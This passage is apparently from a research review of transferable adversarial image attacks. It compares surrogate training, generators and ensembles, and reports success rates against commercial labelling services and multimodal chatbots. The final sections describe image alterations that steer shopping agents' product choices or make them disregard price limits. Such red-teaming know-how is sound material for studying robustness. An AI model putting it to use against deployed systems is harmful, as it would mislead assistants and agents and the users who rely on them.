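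Newer network weights are one possible cause. Wang and colleagues recommend the updated ResNet weights in the software library torchvision, which were trained with stronger data augmentation and resist attacks better. It is unclear whether the results in their own tables use these weights. If they do, the surrogate's gradients could have become less useful to an attacker.

Experiments by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, support this possibility. They trained ResNet-50 surrogates in different ways on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and measured targeted transfer with a cap of 16. VGG-16 gave the target label to 33.6% of images computed on a normally trained surrogate. The rate fell to 15.7% for a surrogate trained on blended pairs of photographs (mixup), 6.5% for one trained on photographs with patches of others pasted in (CutMix), and 4.0%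 for one trained with softened labels (label smoothing). These methods usually make a classifier more accurate, so greater accuracy can come with worse targeted transfer.

The logit attack is not the only one whose rate fell. ODI's rate on VGG-16 was 76.8% in *Logit Margin Matters* but 21.3% in the 2026 benchmark, which suggests that the networks or test conditions differed. Newer weights do not obviously explain the 57.2% on the surrogate, because the Poincaré method reached 100% on the same ResNet-50. The logit loss does nothing to hold down rival labels, which might let a rival's logit rise faster than the target's. However, some setting shared with the attack that uses the losses from *Logit Margin Matters* is a more likely cause, because those losses take rivals into account and still reached only 56.5%.

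Rates for a single pair of designs vary widely even among older studies. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) reports that the logit attack on a standard ResNet-50 transferred to Inception v3 43.6% of the time, while Zhao and colleagues report 9.4%. Both studies used 300 steps and a cap of 16, but their photographs, random transformations and trained copies of the networks differed. A matching rate therefore describes particular trained networks, not just their designs.

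### A slightly robust surrogate

Choosing a different surrogate can help as much as changing the attack. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* compares ResNet-50s adversarially trained with different values of ε, the largest Euclidean length of the changes made to the training images, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. An ε of 0.1 is an RMSD of only about 0.07 out of 255, so the surrogates that worked best on convolutional victims had learned to resist very small changes. The table shows targeted success with the logit loss.

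| Victim | Standard surrogate | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| Inception v3 | 43.6% | 73.1% | 55.0% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 39.6% | 68.9% | 53.6% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

CLIP learned to match images with written descriptions instead of fixed labels, so the targeted attack transferred to a network with a different design and training task. The choice of loss also mattered less with a more robust surrogate. At ε = 1, cross-entropy did better than the logit loss on seven of the eight convolutional victims. A robust surrogate probably takes longer to assign the target label a high probability, which would delay saturation.

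In a second experiment, the researchers altered one photograph until the surrogate's last layer before the logits responded as it did to a second, unrelated photograph. They then used the cosine to measure how closely a victim's internal responses to the two images matched. On VGG-16, the average cosine was 0.33 for images made on the standard surrogate, 0.53 for a slightly robust one (ε = 0.1) and 0.33 again for a highly robust one (ε = 5). On ViT, it rose from 0.07 to 0.21 and fell back to 0.09. Attacks on a standard network can apparently transfer a label by disturbing a few shared features, while attacks on a slightly robust one reproduce much more of the target's internal pattern. A highly robust surrogate probably doesn't respond to many of the faint patterns that ordinary victims use.

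Zhang and colleagues explain the rise and fall by two opposing effects. Adversarial training makes the loss smoother, so the gradient varies less as the image changes, and a direction that works at one point keeps working farther along. It also makes the surrogate's gradients less similar to those of ordinary networks. At small ε, smoothness improves quickly while similarity declines slowly. At larger ε, smoothness barely improves, but similarity keeps declining. They attribute this decline to training on altered images that do not resemble natural ones.

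If that account is right, an attacker should prefer a surrogate that has a smooth loss and was trained only on ordinary images. The next table shows their targeted results on CIFAR-10, with ResNet-18 as the surrogate and a cap of 8. Sharpness-aware training favors weights around which the loss is flat, and the Jacobian penalty discourages logits that change quickly with the pixels.

| Training of the surrogate | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | DenseNet-121 |
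|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 39.4% | 32.7% | 43.6% | 68.8% |
| Adversarial, small changes | 60.7% | 52.4% | 55.6% | 72.6% |
| Sharpness-aware | 74.7% | 65.7% | 76.5% | 94.0% |
| Sharpness-aware with Jacobian penalty | 85.5% | 77.6% | 87.3% | 97.6% |

The results fit the explanation and suggest why SASD-WS, which retrains its surrogate to flatten the loss, did well in the 2026 benchmark. But the theorem behind the explanation gives a lower bound on untargeted success, and Zhang and colleagues say a similar bound holds for targeted success. Their experiments also use only ten labels, while *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* measured targeted success with all 1,000 ImageNet labels.

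Researchers disagree about whether robustness in the surrogate helps. Zhang and colleagues cite a large study of attacks in real-world settings that found no strong link between transfer and adversarial training. They respond that small amounts of robustness help and large amounts hurt, so a comparison that ignores the amount could miss both effects. Robustness in the surrogate can also help when the victim has a defence. In the 2021 experiments, images made on standard surrogates did not make adversarially trained victims predict the target labels, but success increased substantially with the surrogate's robustness.

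### Training a generator for each label

Before the logit attack, the most successful single-surrogate methods trained extra networks for each target label. Transferable targeted perturbations (TTP) trains a generator that turns any photograph into an adversarial image for one label. The generator learns to make the surrogate's responses to its images similar to the surrogate's responses to real photographs of the target class. Once trained, the generator produces an image in a single pass.

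The drawback of TTP is the training it requires. In the version that *Logit Margin Matters* reproduced, each training set had 50,000 images, and TTP also needed real examples of the target class. Covering every ImageNet label would take 1,000 generators. Zhao and colleagues compared TTP with the logit attack on ten target labels, using either ResNet-50 alone or four ResNets of different depths.

| Victim and cap | TTP, one surrogate | Logit, one surrogate | TTP, four ResNets | Logit, four ResNets |
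|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, 16 | 79.6% | 75.9% | 92.9% | 99.4% |
| VGG-16, 16 | 78.6% | 72.5% | 89.6% | 97.7% |
| DenseNet-121, 8 | 37.5% | 44.5% | 63.2% | 92.6% |
| VGG-16, 8 | 46.7% | 46.8% | 66.2% | 87.0% |

TTP was slightly ahead with one surrogate and a cap of 16, but not at a cap of 8. Zhao and colleagues suggest that TTP draws strong patterns typical of the target class, which a tighter cap would weaken. The choice of loss function matters for generators too. When *Logit Margin Matters* trained them with cross-entropy at T = 5 and no examples of the target class, average success on four unseen networks rose from 79.7% to 90.2%.

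M3D, a later generator, trains against two versions of the surrogate and penalises images on which they disagree. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the four transformers assigned the target label to 32.5% to 76.4% of M3D's images, compared with 8.0% to 47.8% of TTP's. L2T did better than M3D on all four transformers without training a generator.

### What several surrogates still add

The logit columns of the TTP comparison also show how much an ensemble helps when the attack on one network is already strong. Adding three more ResNets roughly doubled success at a cap of 8, even though all four surrogates shared one design. At a cap of 16, where there was less room to improve, the four ResNets removed almost all the remaining failures. Each step on four networks takes about four times the computation, and the comparison does not include a single-surrogate attack with four times as many steps.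 However, when Zhao and colleagues raised the steps from 100 to 300, targeted success from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 rose only from 63.3% to 72.5%, so extra computation alone is unlikely to explain so large a gain at a cap of 8.

These results narrow the 2017 claim. Liu and colleagues found that VGG-16 gave the target label to 1% of the images made on ResNet-50, and Zhao and colleagues raised this to 62.7% with smaller changes to the images. For images made on VGG-16 and tested on ResNet-50, the rate rose only from 2% to 11.2%. The two studies used different photographs, target labels and trained networks, so the improved attack may not account for the whole increase. But single-network attacks are not generally limited to near-zero transfer. An attacker with a suitable surrogate can often do without an ensemble, though adding networks still helps a lot when the surrogate is poor or the victim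 is a network like Inception v3.

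## Does it work on commercial systems whose internals are hidden?

Researchers have made commercial systems name or describe things that were not in a picture, without knowing which networks the systems used. Success rates range from 18% of images on two labelling services to more than 90% on some chatbots, but much of that variation comes from differences in how researchers define success. In each test that compared one surrogate with several, the ensemble did much better. Attempts to steer an AI agent's choices rather than its descriptions have had mixed results.

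### Clarifai

Liu and colleagues tested their images on Clarifai, a commercial online image-labelling service. They knew nothing about its network or training data, and its labels differed from ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They sent it no queries while building the images, whereas Papernot and colleagues had trained their surrogates on labels that a service returned.

Liu and colleagues first submitted their 100 original photographs to Clarifai and judged the returned labels correct. They then submitted 400 altered versions from their earlier experiments, four for each photograph. They had made one untargeted and one targeted version using VGG-16 as the surrogate, and one of each using the four networks other than ResNet-152. They report that most of the untargeted images fooled Clarifai but give no exact rate. The table shows the results for the targeted images.

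| Surrogates | Labels unrelated to the true content | Labels close to the target label |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 57% | 2% |
| Four networks together | 76% | 18% |

Clarifai returns a list of labels for each image. For a photograph of a viaduct, the list included "bridge", "arch" and "river". For a version altered to be classified as "window screen", it included "window", "wall", "old" and "decoration". Only "window" is close to the target label, and the others would suit many pictures. A rose hip altered to be classified as "stupa", a domed Buddhist shrine, is a more convincing case. Clarifai labelled the original "fruit" and "food" and the altered version "Buddha" and "temple", which are specific labels that fit a stupa and not a rose hip. A pug altered to be classified as "sea lion" received "sea seal" and "ocean", but also "cute", which would have suited the pug.

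These published examples may make the attack look more successful than Clarifai's full answers would. Liu and colleagues show five labels per image, sorted first by how rarely each label occurred across all the results and then by Clarifai's confidence. This could have left out common labels that still fitted the original picture.

Because Clarifai used its own set of labels, Liu and colleagues could not just count exact matches. They judged by eye which labels were close to the target label, a measure they call subjective. They give no rule for closeness and do not say how many people judged the images or whether the judges knew which surrogates had produced them.

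The difference between 2% and 18% is more trustworthy than either figure alone. Both sets of images used the same photographs and target labels, so lenient judging would probably have raised both rates. The exact 95% confidence intervals, 0.2% to 7.0% and 11.0% to 26.9%, do not overlap. The ensemble images were more distorted, with an RMSD of about 31 compared with 24, but extra distortion alone had not helped target labels transfer between the researchers' own networks.

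The rates for unrelated labels are harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues found that random noise made their own networks mislabel up to a third of the photographs, but they do not report testing Clarifai with it. Some of Clarifai's unrelated labels may therefore be due to poor image quality.

The 18% for Clarifai is also close to the 17.5% average for VGG-16 and GoogLeNet in the leave-one-out test, where no surrogate closely resembled either network. But an attack on those networks counted as a success only if they produced the exact target label, while a similar label was enough for Clarifai, so Clarifai was probably somewhat harder to fool.

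### Google Cloud Vision

Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test on Google Cloud Vision, another commercial labelling service, with much smaller changes to the images. They used 100 photographs that the service recognised correctly, and computed the altered versions over 300 steps on four networks of different designs, capping the changes at 16. A targeted attack succeeded if the target label, or one similar in meaning, was among the service's ten highest-ranked labels. An untargeted attack succeeded if the service did not return the correct label.

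| Loss | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 7% | 51% |
| Poincaré distance with triplet loss | 8% | 44% |
| Logit loss | 18% | 51% |

The scoring rules make targeted attacks look stronger and untargeted ones weaker than the usual rules would. A targeted attack succeeds if the target label appears anywhere in the service's list of ten, while an untargeted attack must push the correct label off the list entirely. If only the first label counted, the targeted rates would be the same or lower and the untargeted rates the same or higher, so the gap of 33 percentage points for the logit loss is a minimum.

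The choice of loss mattered here, as it had for victim networks unlike any of the surrogates. Zhao and colleagues did not submit images made on a single network, so their test does not show how much the ensemble contributed. The best rate equals Clarifai's 18%, but the match means little because the services, the size of the changes and the scoring all differed.

### When the answer is a sentence

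Multimodal language models such as GPT-4o answer questions about a picture in words instead of choosing a label from a fixed list, so an attacker cannot directly raise the probability of a target label. These models typically pass the picture through an image encoder, a network that turns it into a list of numbers called an embedding. The language part of the model then works from the embedding.

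Attackers therefore use image encoders as surrogates, most often versions of CLIP. Because CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, it gives pictures with similar content similar embeddings. The attacker chooses a target image, for example a photograph of a cat, and alters the original picture so that its embedding moves towards that of the cat. If E₁ to E_T are the encoders and x* is the target image, the attack makes the average over all T encoders of

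1 − cos(Eᵢ(x′), Eᵢ(x*))

as small as possible, usually with the same cap on the change to any pixel value as before.

As with classifiers, averaging the loss can hide a failure on one surrogate, because cosine similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 on two encoders give the same average loss as 0.5 on both.

Researchers also have to redefine success. They usually ask the victim model to describe the altered image, then have another language model judge whether the description fits the target. They must decide how much of the target the description has to contain and whether it may also mention the original content.

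### Bard and the chatbots of 2024

In an early test in 2023, Yinpeng Dong, the lead author of the momentum method, and colleagues attacked Google's chatbot Bard. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) gives their success rate on image descriptions as 22%. Any wrong description counted as a success, so this was an untargeted result.

Chuan Liu and colleagues obtained far higher rates with specific targets. They attacked nine multimodal models, six of them commercial, using 12 CLIP encoders as surrogates and the five target classes from their classifier experiments. The table shows how often four of the commercial models mentioned the target class in their descriptions. Each cell gives the rate for a cap of 16, then for a cap of 8.

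| Victim | Cat | Car | Average of five classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% / 58% | 52% / 22% | 86% / 47% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 99% / 68% | 55% / 23% | 86% / 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91% / 56% | 42% / 18% | 73% / 38% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92% / 40% | 50% / 16% | 78% / 32% |

Chuan Liu and colleagues summarise their result for GPT-4o as a success rate above 90%. With a cap of 16, that is true for cats, ships and birds, but not for deer (89%) or cars. Cars were the hardest class for all nine victims, with rates between 42% and 55%, so the cause is more likely to be the target images or the surrogates than any one victim. In an earlier experiment, the researchers suggested that classes such as deer are harder because training data represent them less well, but cars are common in photographs.

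The score in the table is lenient because a description only has to mention the target class. If the target is "cat", a description of a dog with a faint cat in the background counts as a success. Under a stricter score, the attack also fails if a GPT model rates the picture as highly corrupted. With a cap of 8, the attack succeeded more than 30% of the time under the stricter score for most target classes.

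Chuan Liu and colleagues report strict scores only for the smaller cap. With a cap of 16, more pictures would presumably fail because they are visibly corrupted. The researchers write that the original picture's influence fades as the cap grows to 16 and beyond, until the attack amounts to generating a new image. Part of the 99% for cats may therefore come from pictures in which a person could also see traces of a cat.

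They also describe their success rate as 40% higher than that of earlier attacks on commercial models, citing the Bard study. But the two studies attacked different models, with different aims, and scored success differently. Their own experiment provides a cleaner comparison, in which success on commercial models rose with the number of encoders, much as it had for classifiers.

Image encoders were not strictly necessary. In a separate test, Chuan Liu and colleagues computed adversarial images on ensembles of up to 64 ordinary ImageNet networks, then showed them to three open multimodal models. Some of the target classes transferred, and more did with larger ensembles, but the multimodal models were harder to fool than image classifiers.

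### Models of 2025 and 2026

Newer models have since replaced the commercial chatbots in these tests. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, attacked 15 more recent models with a cap of 16. Their aim was harder to achieve than getting a model to mention "cat". They paired 1,000 pictures with 1,000 unrelated target photographs and had each model describe both the altered picture and its target. GPT-4o then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a rating above 0.5 counted as success.

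They compared a single CLIP encoder with an ensemble of three. The table gives results for their method, which filters fine detail out of the gradients, and for M-Attack, an earlier method that matches random crops of the picture to the target image.

| Victim | Yuan and colleagues, one encoder | Yuan and colleagues, three encoders | M-Attack, one encoder | M-Attack, three encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
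| GPT-5.4 | 6.0% | 44.5% | 2.0% | 23.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.0% | 76.8% | 1.0% | 49.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0% | 50.8% | 2.0% | 26.8% |

This result on commercial chatbots nearly repeats the 2017 finding. But the difference may not come only from the number of encoders. The single encoder was a fairly small version of CLIP, and the ensemble added a much larger one, which Yuan and colleagues did not test by itself.

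Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, report higher success rates for three other recent models. They used eight encoders, and used the answers of an open model, Qwen3-VL, to choose which parts of the picture to change most. They did not query the attacked models while making the images. They counted a similarity of only 0.3 as success, and also checked how many of three keywords for the target image appeared in the attacked model's description.

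| What counts as success | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of at least 0.3 | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| At least one keyword | 88% | 81% | 73% |
| At least two keywords | 35% | 26% | 24% |
| All three keywords | 19% | 16% | 10% |

The same images thus fooled GPT-5 either 93% or 19% of the time, depending on how much of the target image a description had to contain to count as a success. Human judges agreed with the automatic similarity score on 93.7% of 300 samples, so the scoring was reasonably consistent, but that agreement doesn't show which rule is right. For most images, the attack seems to have conveyed one element of the target image rather than the whole scene.

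The two sets of experiments also disagree about M-Attack, which both tested. Yuan and colleagues report that it succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 42.1% of cases, while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report only 9%. The lower figure comes from the looser threshold, so scoring cannot explain the gap, and sampling error is far too small to explain it. The encoders and image pairs differed, and the model may have received the images in a different form.

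The ranking of commercial models by how easily they are fooled also differs between studies. Claude models were the easiest to fool in Yuan and colleagues' experiments and the hardest in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's. Neither study is a sound basis for ranking companies by how well their models resist such attacks.

The method from the Bard study almost never worked on newer models. Yuan and colleagues measured a success rate of 0% on six commercial models, and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured 4% to 7%. Chuan Liu and colleagues used the same basic algorithm but reached 99% on GPT-4o when the target was a cat. Getting a model to mention a cat is much easier than getting it to match the description of an arbitrary photograph, which probably explains much of the difference. It cannot explain all of it, because M-Attack did far better than the Bard method under the same scoring. Chuan Liu and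 colleagues may also have benefited from their larger ensemble of 12 encoders, and the newer models may resist this particular algorithm.

Letting a model reason before answering made little difference to how often the attack by Yuan and colleagues succeeded. With reasoning switched on, the success rate changed from 44.5% to 46.1% on GPT-5.4 and from 76.8% to 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest that the attack corrupts what the model perceives before reasoning starts, so the model has only false evidence to reason from.

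### Steering a choice

Some multimodal models now act as computer-use agents, which read screenshots and click or type on a user's behalf. An attacker might want such an agent to buy a particular product. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (Seip and Hein, 2026) tested such an attack on a mock shopping page with five products. The attacker could alter only one product's picture, changing each pixel value by at most 8, and did not control the product's position or the products beside it.

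Seip and Hein's attack alters a picture to increase the share of the model's visual attention that falls on the attacker's product. Attention scores determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next word. When Seip and Hein computed the picture on the same open model that then made the choice, the model chose that product 83.7% of the time on average, compared with 20.7% for unaltered pictures.

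They then optimised each picture on three open models together (Qwen3-VL, GLM-4.6V and Kimi-VL). The table shows how often each model chose the attacker's product when it had to explain its reasoning before acting. A model that chose at random would pick it 20% of the time.

| Model | Relation to the surrogates | Unaltered picture | Altered picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | Surrogate | 20.8% | 89.0% |
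| Kimi-VL | Surrogate | 17.3% | 75.7% |
| SEA-LION-VL | Qwen3-VL with further training | 19.7% | 88.9% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | Qwen3-VL with further training | 20.4% | 51.4% |
| GLM-4.6V-FDM | GLM-4.6V with further training | 22.0% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Commercial, design undisclosed | 23.7% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | Commercial, design undisclosed | 23.5% | 19.1% |

The attack worked on models related to the surrogates but had little effect on the two commercial models. The altered images changed a commercial model's choices by at most 4.4 percentage points across the three types of instruction that Seip and Hein tried. GPT-5.4-nano chose the attacker's product slightly less often with the alteration than without it.

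Seip and Hein attribute the failure to the attack's reliance on internal attention. An attacker who doesn't know how a commercial model is built cannot target the way it distributes attention. Image encoders trained on captioned pictures have more in common, because they all learn, for example, which pictures show a cat. This makes it easier to insert a concept into a description.

Choosing a product also involves a step beyond describing a picture, which mainly requires a model to report what its encoder detects. The model must compare the product with four others, and different models may rank the same products differently. An alteration could change what the encoder detects in a shirt without making the model choose that shirt.

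A second attack in the same experiments supports this distinction. It used four CLIP encoders to push the product picture towards phrases such as "well-designed T-Shirt". Four open models chose the product 19.7% of the time on average, no more often than without the attack. Seip and Hein conclude that CLIP embeddings do not transfer to these models. But Yuan and colleagues used three CLIP encoders to change the descriptions given by Qwen3-VL, one of the four models, and succeeded 80.6% of the time. So alterations computed on CLIP can evidently influence this model when it is describing a picture.

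Those two results differed in more than the task. Yuan and colleagues allowed changes twice as large and gave the victim model the altered picture by itself, whereas the product picture covered only 6.7% of the screen on the shopping page. The smaller change and smaller picture could explain part of the failure even if choices were no harder to steer than descriptions.

Commercial services may also process a picture before it reaches the model. Compressing the altered pictures as high-quality JPEGs reduced the attack's success rate on Qwen3-VL from 93.3% to 26.3%. If a service compresses or resizes screenshots, the attack might fail even on a model similar to the surrogates. Seip and Hein chose two of the smallest commercial models to match the size of their surrogates, so their result may not hold for larger ones.

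Other evidence suggests that attackers can steer a commercial model's decisions. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) describes image alterations meant to make shopping agents disregard price limits. On GPT-4o, which is now outdated, the alterations succeeded 13% of the time when computed on the open model Qwen-VL and 16% when computed on another, LLaVA-1.6. Using both as surrogates raised the rate to 41%, and adding two more models raised it only to 45%. The paper describes these figures as rounded and descriptive, so they are weaker evidence than a full experiment, but they show the same large gain from a second surrogate.

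The type of encoder mattered in that work too. The attack succeeded 82% of the time on a standard CLIP encoder, 52% on EVA-CLIP (a CLIP variant), 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT. An attacker who does not know which encoder a commercial model uses cannot tell which of these rates to expect. One response is to widen the ensemble. *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (2025) uses 19 CLIP-type encoders, including SigLIP models, that vary in design and training data.
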